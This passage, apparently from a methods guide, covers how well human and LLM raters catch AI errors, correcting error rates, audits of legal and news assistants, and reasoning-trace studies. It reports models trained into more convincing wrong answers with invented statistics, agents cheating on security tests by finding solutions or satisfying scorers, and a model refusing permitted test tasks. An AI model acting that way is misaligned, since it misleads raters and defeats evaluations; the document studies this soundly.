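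Training barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their mistakes harder to spot. Sensitivity, the share of wrong answers that raters rejected, fell from 59% to 35% in one version of the passage task, from 53% to 30% in another, and from 70% to 52% for programs. (The paper gives the share they accepted instead.) After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and sometimes included convincing invented statistics, and some of their faulty programs passed every test the raters wrote.

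The models were small and are now long outdated, and the reward for programs was crude because they only had to pass the two simplest tests. When the researchers rewarded true correctness instead, the models misled raters far less often. The study still shows that sensitivity depends on the system as well as the rater, so a figure measured on an old model may not hold for its successor.

The time limits probably mattered too. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which is too much to read properly in three minutes. Wen and colleagues didn't vary the limits, so we can't tell from their results how much extra time would help. A reviewer could find out by removing the limit for a random part of the sample and comparing how many known errors the raters catch with and without it.

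### Checking against sources

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind had 475 people recruited online fact-check 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini models. The raters could search the web, and their individual judgments were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was right 80.6% of the time. If the raters had made mistakes independently, a vote among five of them would have been right about 90% of the time, so they must often have been wrong about the same sentences. The study measured accuracy against the judgments of more careful human raters, who may also have made some mistakes.

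An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, but it did worse than people on the 280 sentences it was least confident about (60.5% against 71.3%). Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when the people also saw the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its verdict. Raters who saw the verdict and the AI's confidence relied on them too much. Showing only the evidence stopped helping once raters had more practice, so a reviewer who adopts this method should keep testing it.

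Raters may not read the sources they are given. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with the help of a fictitious AI system. The system was wrong half the time, and its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but were told not to do their own searches.

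| Supplied with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.8% | 67.2% |
| Explanation | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| Sources | 31.8% | 73.4% |
| Both | 23.1% | 79.9% |

The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, which helps explain why the participants rejected so few wrong answers. Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. Sources helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, but 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. People rejected 37.0% of wrong answers when they opened a source, compared with 24.2% when they had sources but opened none. Part of that gap may exist because careful people are more likely to open sources.

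A codebook can therefore require raters to open the cited page and copy the sentence that supports each claim. The library's second rater, who accepted the promise of a reminder because it sounded plausible, would then have found that no sentence on the page supported it.

### Experts and lay raters

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge a model's answers to difficult exam problems in math, physics and chemistry. Half the answers were wrong. Among participants who saw only the answer, those who said they already knew the solution judged correctly 80.0% of the time, while those who said they couldn't solve the problem did so 46.7% of the time, no better than chance. The gap is large, although these groups were small and participants rated their own knowledge.

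Other participants also saw an explanation. An argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0%, and of wrong ones from 54.2% to 58.0%. Arguments for and against it raised acceptance of right answers to 67.7% and lowered acceptance of wrong ones to 46.9%. Palod and colleagues recommend showing both sides. The idea is worth testing further, but with 25 people in each group judging four wrong answers apiece, the drop in acceptance of wrong answers is about seven judgments and could easily be due to chance.

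Experts may also miss errors outside their field. In a small pretest for *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders* (2026), a programmer and two clinical psychologists looked for problems in a software specification without knowing that it contained three planted errors. All three reviewers noticed an ethical problem with surveillance. Only the programmer noticed a security hole, and nobody fully identified a logical contradiction. A review that covers several kinds of error may therefore need a different expert for each.

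For some qualities there is no known truth to test experts against. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) found that experts agreed with one another more than online raters did when judging how well people comforted each other in conversations. This shows that the experts were more consistent, but it doesn't show that they were right.

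### Length, references and the author's name

In the experiments in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators treated dense text and many references as signs of quality, even when the references were irrelevant or not credible. One way to limit these effects is to split an answer into separate statements and have raters check each one, much as Jain and colleagues did with sentences.

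Being told who wrote a text can also sway raters. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), people compared a person's passage with an AI's and chose the better match for a literary style. They chose the AI's passage 55.3% of the time without labels, 47.8% with correct labels and 61.5% when the researchers secretly swapped the labels. LLM judges show a similar bias. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues, 2025), putting false model names on blog posts shifted the judges' votes by up to 50 percentage points.

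These two studies tested judgments of style and quality, so they don't show how much a model's name affects human fact-checking. Hiding the name is still worthwhile because it takes little effort, though it may not fully work because raters can still guess the model. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), some participants rejected the stated source of a comment because the style didn't match what they expected from a human or an AI. Reviewers can remove giveaways such as the model's own name or usual sign-off, then ask raters at the end to guess which system wrote each answer. If they guess better than chance, the blinding was incomplete.

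### When the standard changes during the reading

Criteria drift, a change in graders' standards as they see more answers, can make two systems look different when they aren't. Shankar and colleagues observed it among nine software developers who graded a model's attempts to pick out names from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of failure, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two developers at first failed any answer that listed something other than a proper noun, but later decided that most of the items being proper nouns was enough. On two occasions, one developer failed an answer only to stay consistent with earlier grades.

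Suppose the library's raters read 100 answers from the old chatbot and then 100 from the new one. In each set, ten answers round a late fee to the nearest pound. The raters flag the ten in the first set, then decide that rounding is harmless and pass the ten in the second. The new chatbot's error rate appears 10 percentage points lower, although both chatbots made the same mistake equally often.

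The remedy is to settle the rule, update the codebook and relabel all the earlier answers, including those that seemed straightforward, without looking at the old labels. Shuffling the two systems' answers together before anyone starts reading also helps, because any remaining drift then affects both systems about equally. To check for drift, the reviewer can repeat some early answers near the end and count how many labels change.

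### Correcting for rater error

If a reviewer knows the raters' sensitivity and specificity, it is possible to estimate the true error rate from the rate they report. Raters flag some false answers correctly and some sound answers by mistake, so

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

The observed rate is the share of all answers that raters flag, and the true rate is the share that are in fact false. Solving for the true rate gives

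true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for inaccurate medical tests. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula for LLM judges. The denominator is how often raters flag false answers minus how often they flag sound ones. If it is zero, the labels contain no information about the true rate.

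Suppose two systems each give false answers 20% of the time, but the second writes more smoothly. Raters flag 5% of each system's correct answers as false, so specificity is 95%. They catch 70% of the first system's false answers but only 40% of the second's.

| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| False answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 0.20 × 70% = 14% | 0.20 × 40% = 8% |
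| Sound answers flagged, as a share of all answers | 0.80 × 5% = 4% | 0.80 × 5% = 4% |
| Observed rate | 18% | 12% |
| Corrected rate | (0.18 − 0.05) / (0.70 − 0.05) = 20% | (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.40 − 0.05) = 20% |

The second system appears to make a third fewer errors, although the true rates are equal. A larger sample would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. With 1,000 answers from each system, the p-value for the difference would be about 0.0002. Hiding the systems' names wouldn't help, because raters would still see the writing that misleads them.

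The correction needs a separate sensitivity for each system. If the reviewer used the average of 55% for both, the corrected rates would be 26% and 14%, and the false gap would double from 6 points to 12. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same problem with LLM judges on a test of biology questions. Applying one model's calibration to both models produced a confident result in favor of the wrong one.

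### Planting errors to measure sensitivity

The most direct way to measure sensitivity is to have experts thoroughly check a random sample of each system's answers, including those the raters passed. This takes a lot of work. To find 50 false answers, the experts must check about 250 if 20% of answers are false, and about 2,500 if 2% are.

Planting errors takes less work. The reviewer mixes known false answers into the raters' pile at random and counts how many the raters catch. The reviewer can measure specificity in the same way, using sound answers that experts have already checked. The reviewer then excludes all these test answers when calculating the system's error rate.

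Planted errors have to be about as hard to spot as real ones. The raters who caught more than 97% of Hosking and colleagues' mismatched answers would have seemed almost perfect if that had been the only test. A better method is to have each system write its own false answers. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* did this by asking ChatGPT to explain why an incorrect answer was correct. Even then, planted errors may differ from the ones a system makes unprompted, so experts should still check some real answers.

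A small test leaves the corrected rate very uncertain. If raters catch 20 of 50 errors planted in the second system's answers, the Wilson interval for sensitivity is 28% to 54%. With an observed rate of 12% and a specificity of 95%, the true rate could be from about 14% to 31%, even before allowing for uncertainty in the other two figures. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes how to include all three sources of uncertainty by repeatedly redrawing the sample, the sensitivity and the specificity at random, calculating a corrected rate each time, and taking the middle 95% of the results.

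Correcting a measured rate for classification errors sometimes changes it very little. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic scanner to look for security flaws in skills, which are add-ons for AI agents, and flagged 26.1% of the skills. In a test on 200 skills, the scanner's sensitivity was 82.5% and its specificity 94.2%, which gives a corrected rate of 26.5%, because the missed flaws and false alarms almost canceled out. The uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity alone still gives an interval of roughly 22% to 31% for the corrected rate.

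The formula can also give impossible estimates when errors are rare. If raters with a specificity of 95% happen to flag less than 5% of a sample, the formula gives a negative error rate. Reviewers usually replace it with zero, though the system may still make errors.

Low sensitivity also makes a sample with no flagged answers less reassuring. If raters flag none of 100 randomly chosen answers, the upper limit on the rate of flagged answers is about 3% by the rule of three. But if they catch only one error in five, up to about 15% of the answers could be false. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of an LLM judge with roughly that sensitivity, concludes that a rate of zero from such a judge sets no upper limit on the true rate without separate human labels.

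## Hand-coded audits of products and agents

Auditors of real products have to choose a sample, write a codebook and check their raters, often without the company's help. Three large audits published in 2025 covered legal research tools, AI assistants that answer questions about the news, and agents attempting computer security tasks. None planted known errors to measure how many the raters missed, so the results depend on how the auditors chose the answers, defined a failure and checked the labels.

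### Legal research tools

Courts have punished lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented, and companies that sell legal research tools have advertised theirs as free of hallucinations. These tools use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a legal database and gives the documents it finds to a language model along with the question. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters tools, Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI. For comparison, it also tested OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-4 without a database.

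They put the same 202 questions to each system:

- 80 on general legal research, including questions from practice bar exams;
- 70 on law that differs between courts or had recently changed;
- 22 with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels;
- 30 on simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

The researchers registered the questions on 22 March 2024, before running all but one of them, so they couldn't choose questions because a tool had failed on them. They later reworded 15 questions slightly and report that leaving those out makes little difference, with GPT-4's hallucination rate falling from 43% to 39%. The 39% must be a miscalculation. GPT-4 hallucinated on 87 of the 202 questions. Ten of the reworded questions were about local court rules, and it hallucinated on only six of those,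 so at most 11 of the 87 hallucinations can be among the 15 reworded questions. That leaves at least 76 in 187, or 41%. The researchers probably divided by 202 instead of 187. The correct figures would be closer to the original ones, so the rewording doesn't threaten the result.

### A definition in two parts

Under the codebook, raters first decided whether an answer was correct. Any false statement made it incorrect, even one that didn't matter to the question. If the answer was correct, they checked whether it was grounded, meaning that it cited legal documents that supported its key statements and still applied. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was incorrect or if it was misgrounded, meaning that it cited a source for something the source did not support.

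For example, an answer might correctly state that the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. If it cites *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision that established the right, it counts as accurate. If it cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, it counts as a hallucination, because that case has nothing to do with marriage. If it cites nothing, it counts as incomplete, a category that also includes refusals.

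This definition is broader than one that covers only invented cases. Lexis+ AI cited a real Missouri Supreme Court decision as authority for a law against camping on state land, but the court had struck down the law in that decision. A lawyer who checked only that the case exists would miss the error. Magesh and colleagues argue that such errors may be more dangerous than invented cases because they are harder to spot.

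The codebook is debatable in places. A case citation with the year off by one counted as incorrect, and therefore as a hallucination, although most people would call it a slip. But only ten questions asked for a formatted citation, and leaving them out would change the rates for Lexis+ AI and Westlaw by less than one percentage point.

The researchers labeled the answers themselves. One of three people labeled each answer, and a fourth then labeled a random sample of 48, stratified by system and question type. The fourth rater had not seen the earlier labels or discussed them with anyone, and knew the rules only from the written codebook. The labels matched on 41 of the 48 answers (85.4%), and kappa was 0.77, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.93.

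If the sample was split evenly across the four systems, it contained about 12 answers from each. That is too few to show whether raters agreed less about one system than another, for example because its answers were longer. The published figures also don't show whether the fourth rater was stricter or more lenient than the others.

### The same rate for two very different tools

| System | Hallucinated | 95% interval | Incomplete | Accurate | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
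|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 34 (17%) | 12–23% | 37 | 131 | 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 34 (17%) | 12–23% | 128 | 40 | 46% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 66 (33%) | 27–39% | 51 | 85 | 44% |
| GPT-4 | 87 (43%) | 36–50% | 17 | 98 | 47% |

The hallucination rates for the commercial tools range from about one in six to one in three. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI have the same rate, but Ask Practical Law AI's is that low only because it left most questions without a complete answer. Almost half of the complete answers it gave were wrong or misgrounded. For a lawyer deciding whether to trust an answer, the last column is more useful than the first.

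The hallucination rates of Lexis+ AI and Westlaw differ by far more than chance would explain (p < 0.001). Magesh and colleagues suggest that length is one reason, since Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219, and a longer answer has more chances to contain an error. As a rough estimate, if every stretch of text had the same chance of containing an error, lengthening Lexis+ AI's answers to 350 words would raise its hallucination rate from 17% to about 25%, closing about half of the gap. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Ask Practical Law AI wrote the shortest answers, at 175 words, and had the highest hallucination rate of the three tools among complete answers.

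The researchers also compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved. They judged that faulty reasoning about the documents contributed to 61% of Westlaw's hallucinations and 28% of Lexis+ AI's, and that poor retrieval contributed to 20% of Westlaw's and 47% of Lexis+ AI's. These labels suggest where each company should look first, but they are weak evidence about causes because the researchers could see which documents a tool had found but not which passages the model had received.

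The comparison with GPT-4 is less reliable than the comparison between the commercial tools. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, although it had no case database to search. They gave the commercial tools only the question. The instruction made the answers easier to compare, but it may also have led GPT-4 to invent sources, which would make retrieval look more helpful than it is.

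### The dispute over which product to test

The first version of the study, from May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates at Double* (2024) recounts the criticism that followed. Ask Practical Law AI searches only a collection of how-to guides, checklists and similar material, so critics thought it unfair to compare it with Lexis+ AI, which searches cases and statutes. Thomson Reuters said the researchers had used the tool for something it was not intended to do.

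Daniel Ho, who co-wrote the study, told LawNext that Thomson Reuters had not granted three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. He saw this as an example of the lack of transparency that the study criticized. The comparison was lopsided, but the company had prevented a better one by not granting access.

One critic at a law firm gave the Westlaw tool a question that Ask Practical Law AI had got wrong, and it answered correctly. Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access to the Westlaw tool, and they ran all 202 questions on it between 23 and 27 May. It gave many more accurate answers than Ask Practical Law AI, as the critics had expected, but it also hallucinated on almost twice as many questions.

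Both companies disputed the rates. Thomson Reuters said its internal testing had found a lower one, according to Legal Tech News' *Updated Stanford Report Finds High Hallucination Rates on Westlaw AI* (2024). LexisNexis also reported a much lower rate in its own analysis and told LawNext that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly. These statements could be consistent with the study, because a company that counted only invented cases would find far fewer hallucinations in the same answers. LawNext also noted that a Thomson Reuters executive's claim that retrieval cut hallucinations "to nearly zero" was about invented cases and statutes in the Westlaw tool. To settle the dispute, the companies would have to publish their questions, codebooks and labels.

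The figures describe the tools as they were in 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April that year, just after the researchers had finished testing the old one and a month before they tested Westlaw. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns that the study covered neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor Westlaw's CoCounsel, released in August 2025. It also describes an April 2026 decision in which a US appeals court found false quotations and misleading arguments in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, although the brief cited real cases. Newer tools therefore still seem to produce misgrounded answers, but one brief can't show how common they are.

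### News answers rated by 271 journalists

The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, ran a much larger audit. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. They collected the answers between 24 May and 10 June 2025.

All the broadcasters used the same 30 core questions, translated where necessary. The organizers took a long list of popular searches by BBC audiences, added data from the EBU, and kept the questions on which the most broadcasters had published something. They didn't select for difficulty. The questions included "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" One broadcaster worked in two languages, so there were 23 sets of 30 questions for four assistants, or 2,760 possible answers. Raters labeled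 2,709 of them. They also labeled 353 answers to extra questions on local and national news, but the headline figures exclude these.

The test differed from ordinary use in two ways. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, and broadcasters that normally block the assistants lifted the block during the test. The raters did not penalize an assistant for using other sources, but the request may have prompted some false claims about sources. In one answer, Gemini presented a joke from a satirical radio segment as news from Radio France, but linked to a video from *The Telegraph*.

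The raters, 271 journalists from the broadcasters, did not know which assistant had written each answer. They rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and whether the assistant had added a slant of its own. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". On accuracy, an issue was significant if it could materially mislead the reader.

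The raters found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers and an issue of some kind in 81%. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%.

The overall figure of 45% depends heavily on Gemini, which had a significant issue in 76% of its answers, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure would have been about 34%. Nearly all of the difference came from sourcing, where 72% of Gemini's answers had a significant issue. The 45% gives each assistant equal weight, so it describes what an average user sees only if people use all four equally.

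### One reader per answer, and no agreement figure

The 271 journalists rated only about 11 answers each on average. This spread the work and covered many languages, but no one read enough answers to develop a steady standard. The organizers tried to compensate beforehand with written and video briefings and examples of the difference between "some" and "significant" issues for each criterion.

After the rating, a team at each broadcaster checked whether each significant issue had clear evidence and whether the rater had classified it correctly. The central team then checked the data again. These checks were a serious effort to remove false alarms, but the teams gave less attention to answers that raters had passed. The experiments on rater accuracy showed that people often miss errors in confident text, so the checked labels could still leave out many significant issues.

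The report gives no agreement statistic. This omission matters most at the line between "some" and "significant" problems, because 36% of all answers (the difference between the 81% and the 45%) had a problem that a stricter rater might have called significant. The comparisons between assistants are safer than the overall rate, because the same broadcasters rated all four. Comparisons between countries are much weaker, because a higher rate in one country could mean that the assistants did worse in its language or that its journalists were stricter. It would help separate these explanations if people who read two of the languages rated a shared set of answers.

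The journalists also worked for organizations with a stake in the result. The report asks regulators to act and calls for publishers to have more control over how AI companies use their content. That is a good reason to have outside raters repeat a random part of the work, though it doesn't make the labels wrong. It would also help if raters applied the codebook to ordinary news articles without knowing who wrote them. The report acknowledges that news organizations sometimes make the same kinds of mistakes, and readers can't tell how alarming 81% is without knowing how journalists' own work would score.

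The 2,709 answers came from only 30 questions, so the result is less precise than the number of answers suggests. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers to a question about how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. The report lists the six highest and six lowest rates. If the other 18 questions were spread evenly in between, the intraclass correlation would be about 0.04. With about 90 answers to each question, that gives a design effect of about 5. If the overall rate varies between questions to a similar degree, the 95% interval for similar new questions is about 41% to 49%, instead of the 43% to 47% that the same number of independent answers would give.

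The BBC had run a similar study earlier, and the share of its answers with a significant issue fell from 51% in that study to 37% in the new one. The EBU presents this as an improvement, which is plausible, but the questions also changed. The organizers had to set the new ones further in advance, so fewer concerned fast-moving stories, which assistants are known to handle badly. The BBC also had at most 120 answers in the core set, which would give an interval of about 29% to 46% around the new figure, although it added extra questions to make the comparison more robust.

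The audit describes the assistants of mid-2025. ChatGPT's free version then used GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced with a version of GPT-5 before the report came out that October.

### Refusals in 6,390 agent transcripts

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) audited one of its own tests in *Assuring Agent Safety Evaluations By Analysing Transcripts* (2025). Nine models made ten attempts at each of 71 computer security tasks, producing 6,390 transcripts, many of them more than 10,000 words long. In each task, an agent had to find a hidden piece of text, called a flag, by getting past some form of protection. The institute code-named the models A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, with the letter standing for the developer.

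The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts. To check whether these scores reflected what the models could do, institute staff first read a selection of failed transcripts from ten tasks, looking for bugs and other signs that the test had limited a model's performance.

The reviewers noticed that model B4 kept refusing, often by submitting its refusal as if it were the flag. Other models gave up less conspicuously, for example by declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. Because the review was exploratory, it couldn't show how often the models refused.

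The institute then measured the length of every transcript by computer. About 30% of B4's transcripts ran to around 800 messages, and in these, 95% of the model's messages were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 therefore did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its 710 attempts, or about 213. The count has no sampling error because it covered every attempt. The true number could be higher because shorter transcripts could also contain refusals.

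The effect on B4's score depends on where the refusals fell. If they were spread evenly, B4 still made about seven real attempts at each task. For a task it could solve one time in five, its chance of at least one success would fall from 89% with ten attempts to 79% with seven. If the refusals were concentrated, B4 might never have tried almost a third of the tasks, and its score would not measure its ability on those. The institute assumes something close to this when it moves from 30% of attempts to "a third of our tasks". There is some support for this assumption, because B4 hardly used its two main tools on seven of ten tasks that no model solved.

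The institute used an LLM judge to check individual messages in a subset of the transcripts for less obvious ways of giving up. In failed attempts, models B1, B2 and B3 claimed that the task was unsolvable, asked for more information or told the user what to do in 20% to 60% of their messages. Staff only spot-checked the judge's labels, so these figures are less certain than the count of B4's refusals. Each check cost about £30 for 90 failed transcripts. Running one on all 6,390 transcripts would have cost about £2,100 at that rate, and probably less because successful attempts tended to be shorter.

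The institute criticized its own reading. It said that a tighter protocol should have:

- defined what counts as an issue;
- required readers to record whether each feature was present or absent, and how often it occurred within a transcript;
- set a sampling rule that would put statistical limits on how common a feature was across all the transcripts.

It also acknowledged that the analysis couldn't show which problems would disappear with different instructions or a different agent set-up.

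These criticisms are fair, and the account also omits the number of transcripts read, the number of readers and any measure of their agreement. These gaps matter little for the main finding, because the reading only had to suggest what to count, and anyone with the transcripts can repeat the count. They matter more for the impressions that the institute did not follow up, such as its observation that A4 wavered between approaches. The account does not show whether that describes most of A4's failures or a memorable few.

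### Searching transcripts for cheating

CAISI, the US government's center for testing AI models, searched its old transcripts for cheating. An agent cheats on a test if it finds the answer somewhere it wasn't meant to look, such as in a published solution, or satisfies the scoring program without doing the task.

CAISI had too many transcripts to read by hand, so it used three language models to score each one against a list of known ways to cheat (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). The models also received information about the intended solution, which makes it easier to tell a forbidden shortcut from an unusual but honest approach. CAISI averaged their confidence scores and reported cases that reached a set threshold.

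People then checked every reported case of successful cheating. CAISI found that success was relatively rare on most of its tests but that attempts seemed much more common. However, the estimate of attempts rests on the models' labels. CAISI also warns that its tool may have missed cases, so the number of confirmed successes is a minimum.

### What each sample represents

| Audit | Where the answers or runs came from | Who labeled them | Agreement between raters |
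|---|---|---|---|
| Magesh and colleagues | 202 legal questions, meant to be challenging | The researchers | 85.4% on 48 answers, kappa 0.77 |
| EBU | 30 popular news questions, asked by 22 broadcasters | 271 journalists | Not reported |
| UK AISI | Every attempt at 71 of its own security tasks | Staff and programs, with an LLM judge for some messages | Not reported |
| CAISI | Transcripts kept from earlier tests | Language models, with people checking reported successes | Not reported |

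None of these samples came from records of ordinary use. Magesh and colleagues point out that only the companies know what lawyers ask, and they state that their rates do not estimate how often users meet a hallucination. They were testing the claim that retrieval had solved the problem, and even a small fraction of the 34 hallucinations from Lexis+ AI would have been enough to refute it. The EBU's questions are closer to ordinary use because people had searched for them, but people may ask an assistant different things than they ask a search engine.

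The headline rates can't be ranked against each other either, because the audits treated missing sources differently. The legal audit classed a true answer without any source as incomplete rather than as a failure, but the EBU counted a lack of sources as a sourcing problem. If the legal audit had counted all incomplete answers as failures, Lexis+ AI's rate would have been 35% instead of 17%, and Westlaw's 58% instead of 33%. The EBU's 20% for accuracy is closer to what most people mean by a wrong answer, but it leaves out true claims attributed to the wrong source.

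Readers can partly adapt an audit to their own needs if it publishes results for each type of question, as Magesh and colleagues do. On 20 questions asking for an established legal rule, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on none and Westlaw on nine. On 20 questions about how one Supreme Court decision had treated another, Lexis+ AI hallucinated on eight and Westlaw on five. For a firm with four rule questions to every question about earlier decisions, the weighted rates would be 8% for Lexis+ AI and 41% for Westlaw. With the opposite mix, they would be 32% and 29%. These figures are rough, because with only 20 questions the confidence interval for even a rate of zero reaches 16%. But they show that the better tool for one firm may have no advantage at another.

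## Experiments on how people read reasoning traces

Suppose the library's chatbot gives a wrong return date, and a rater writes that it failed because the reasoning trace allowed three renewals instead of two. The rater can check the number of renewals against the lending page, but can't easily tell whether the mistake affected the answer, because that depends on what the model would have written without it. Researchers can find out by changing the trace and letting the model continue. Two recent studies did this and then tested whether readers could tell from the text which steps affected the answer. The readers were people in one study and machines in the other.

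### Deleting one sentence

Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested people. They identified causes by deletion:

1. Split a trace into sentences and choose one as the target.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and keep all the others.
3. Have the model write the target sentence again.
4. If the new sentence has a different meaning, count the deleted sentence as a cause of the target.

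The traces came from two open models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, which each solved 15 problems from GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. The researchers never deleted the sentence just before the target, because the model would have written it again. The models always chose the most probable next word, so only the deletion could change the text. An LLM judge scored how similar the old and new sentences were. The researchers used only the clearest cases and agreed with the judge on all 200 cases they checked by hand.

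The 80 participants were native English speakers with university degrees, and the best scorers earned a bonus. All participants answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed a math problem and a trace up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked as options. Exactly one of the four was a cause of the target. As a hint, participants also saw how the target would have begun without that sentence.

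In one example, James runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out the total distance. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The options are:

- A: "Okay, let's see. James is doing sprints, right?"
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 meters
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: "First, let's understand the components here."

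Levy and colleagues offer this question for readers to try. The target repeats the 60 meters mentioned in B, which makes B the natural choice, but the figure also appears in the problem itself, so the model might well write the same sentence without B. The hint was that the target would otherwise have begun "So first, maybe I should find".

The paper does give the answer to a question about sheep. Seattle has 20 sheep and Charleston has four times as many, and in the target sentence the model multiplies 20 by 4. The correct answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep." Without that sentence, the model began "So if I can figure out how many sheep Charleston has". At least half of the participants chose an early sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. Deleting it made no real difference, perhaps because the model repeats the statement just before the target.

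Participants got 29% of the questions right on average, compared with 25% for guessing. A technical background, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no significant difference. Individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Their standard deviation was 8.6 points, whereas luck alone would give about 6.4, so some people may have been slightly better at the task than others.

Pooling the answers helped little. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same option, and that option was correct on 10 of them, or 40%. (The abstract gives 42%, but a percentage of 25 questions must be a multiple of four.) The Wilson interval runs from 23% to 59%, so these shared answers may have been no more accurate than guesses.

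Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's traces but only 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing. Something in the Qwen3 questions must have drawn readers to the wrong options. But there were only about 25 questions per model, and having 80 people answer them doesn't make the questions more varied. The gap may therefore come from the choice of questions rather than a lasting difference between the models. The overall margin of four points over guessing might also disappear with new questions.

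### A narrow meaning of "cause"

In some of the published questions, deleting the crucial sentence changes the target sentence very little. In one, the model has to find 25% of 16. The target is "So, 16 divided by 4 is 4", and without the crucial sentence the model begins "So, 25% of 16 is 0.25". Both are ways of calculating the same number, yet the deletion counted as a change of meaning.

In another example, the model works out the price of 16 glasses and then writes "Wait, is that right?" The sentence "Okay, let's see", which opens the trace, caused this doubt. Without it, the model went straight to the total. Participants most often chose a calculation of the discounted price as the cause.

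One possible explanation is that the model was almost equally likely to double-check or to finish, and a trivial change to the text changed which one it did. Levy and colleagues had the models always take the most probable word to remove random variation, so a shift from 51% to 49% looks the same in their results as a shift from 99% to 1%.

The problems were also very easy for the models, which solved all of them. If a model would reach 540 meters by almost any route, a single sentence can influence little except the order and wording of what follows. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that they used only simple math and two open models, and that asking about one direct cause at a time simplifies what are really many interacting influences. They expect the main result to hold in other domains.

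The experiment is good evidence that people can't predict which deletion will change a model's next sentence, but much weaker evidence that they misunderstand the argument in a trace. Someone could follow every step of the sprint calculation, spot any mistake in it and still fail this test.

### Resampling the rest of the trace

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured what a step does to the final answer instead of the next sentence. They let the model continue many times from just before the step and many times from just after it, and counted how often it reached the answer it had originally given:

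importance = probability of that answer after the step − probability before the step

In a trace for a competition geometry problem, the model twice writes that it may have made an error. The first remark, "maybe I made an error in the problem setup", did not change the probability of the final answer. The second, much later, was "maybe my error is in the coordinate assignment for point A". It exposed a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52% to 94%.

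Du and colleagues describe the two remarks as indistinguishable in importance from their text alone. That is a little too strong, because the second names a specific fault, which a reader could confirm by checking the coordinates. But the reader would have to do that geometry to tell the remarks apart, since both have the same tone of self-correction.

The estimates take a lot of computing. The researchers ran 50 continuations from each point, which is plenty to detect a jump from 52% to 94%. Detecting a change of 10 points near 50% would take about 390 continuations per point, by the power formula used earlier for the ReAct comparison. They therefore pooled the results from neighboring steps wherever the probability seemed to stay level. They called a step consequential if it was at least 95% likely to have changed the probability by more than 10 points.

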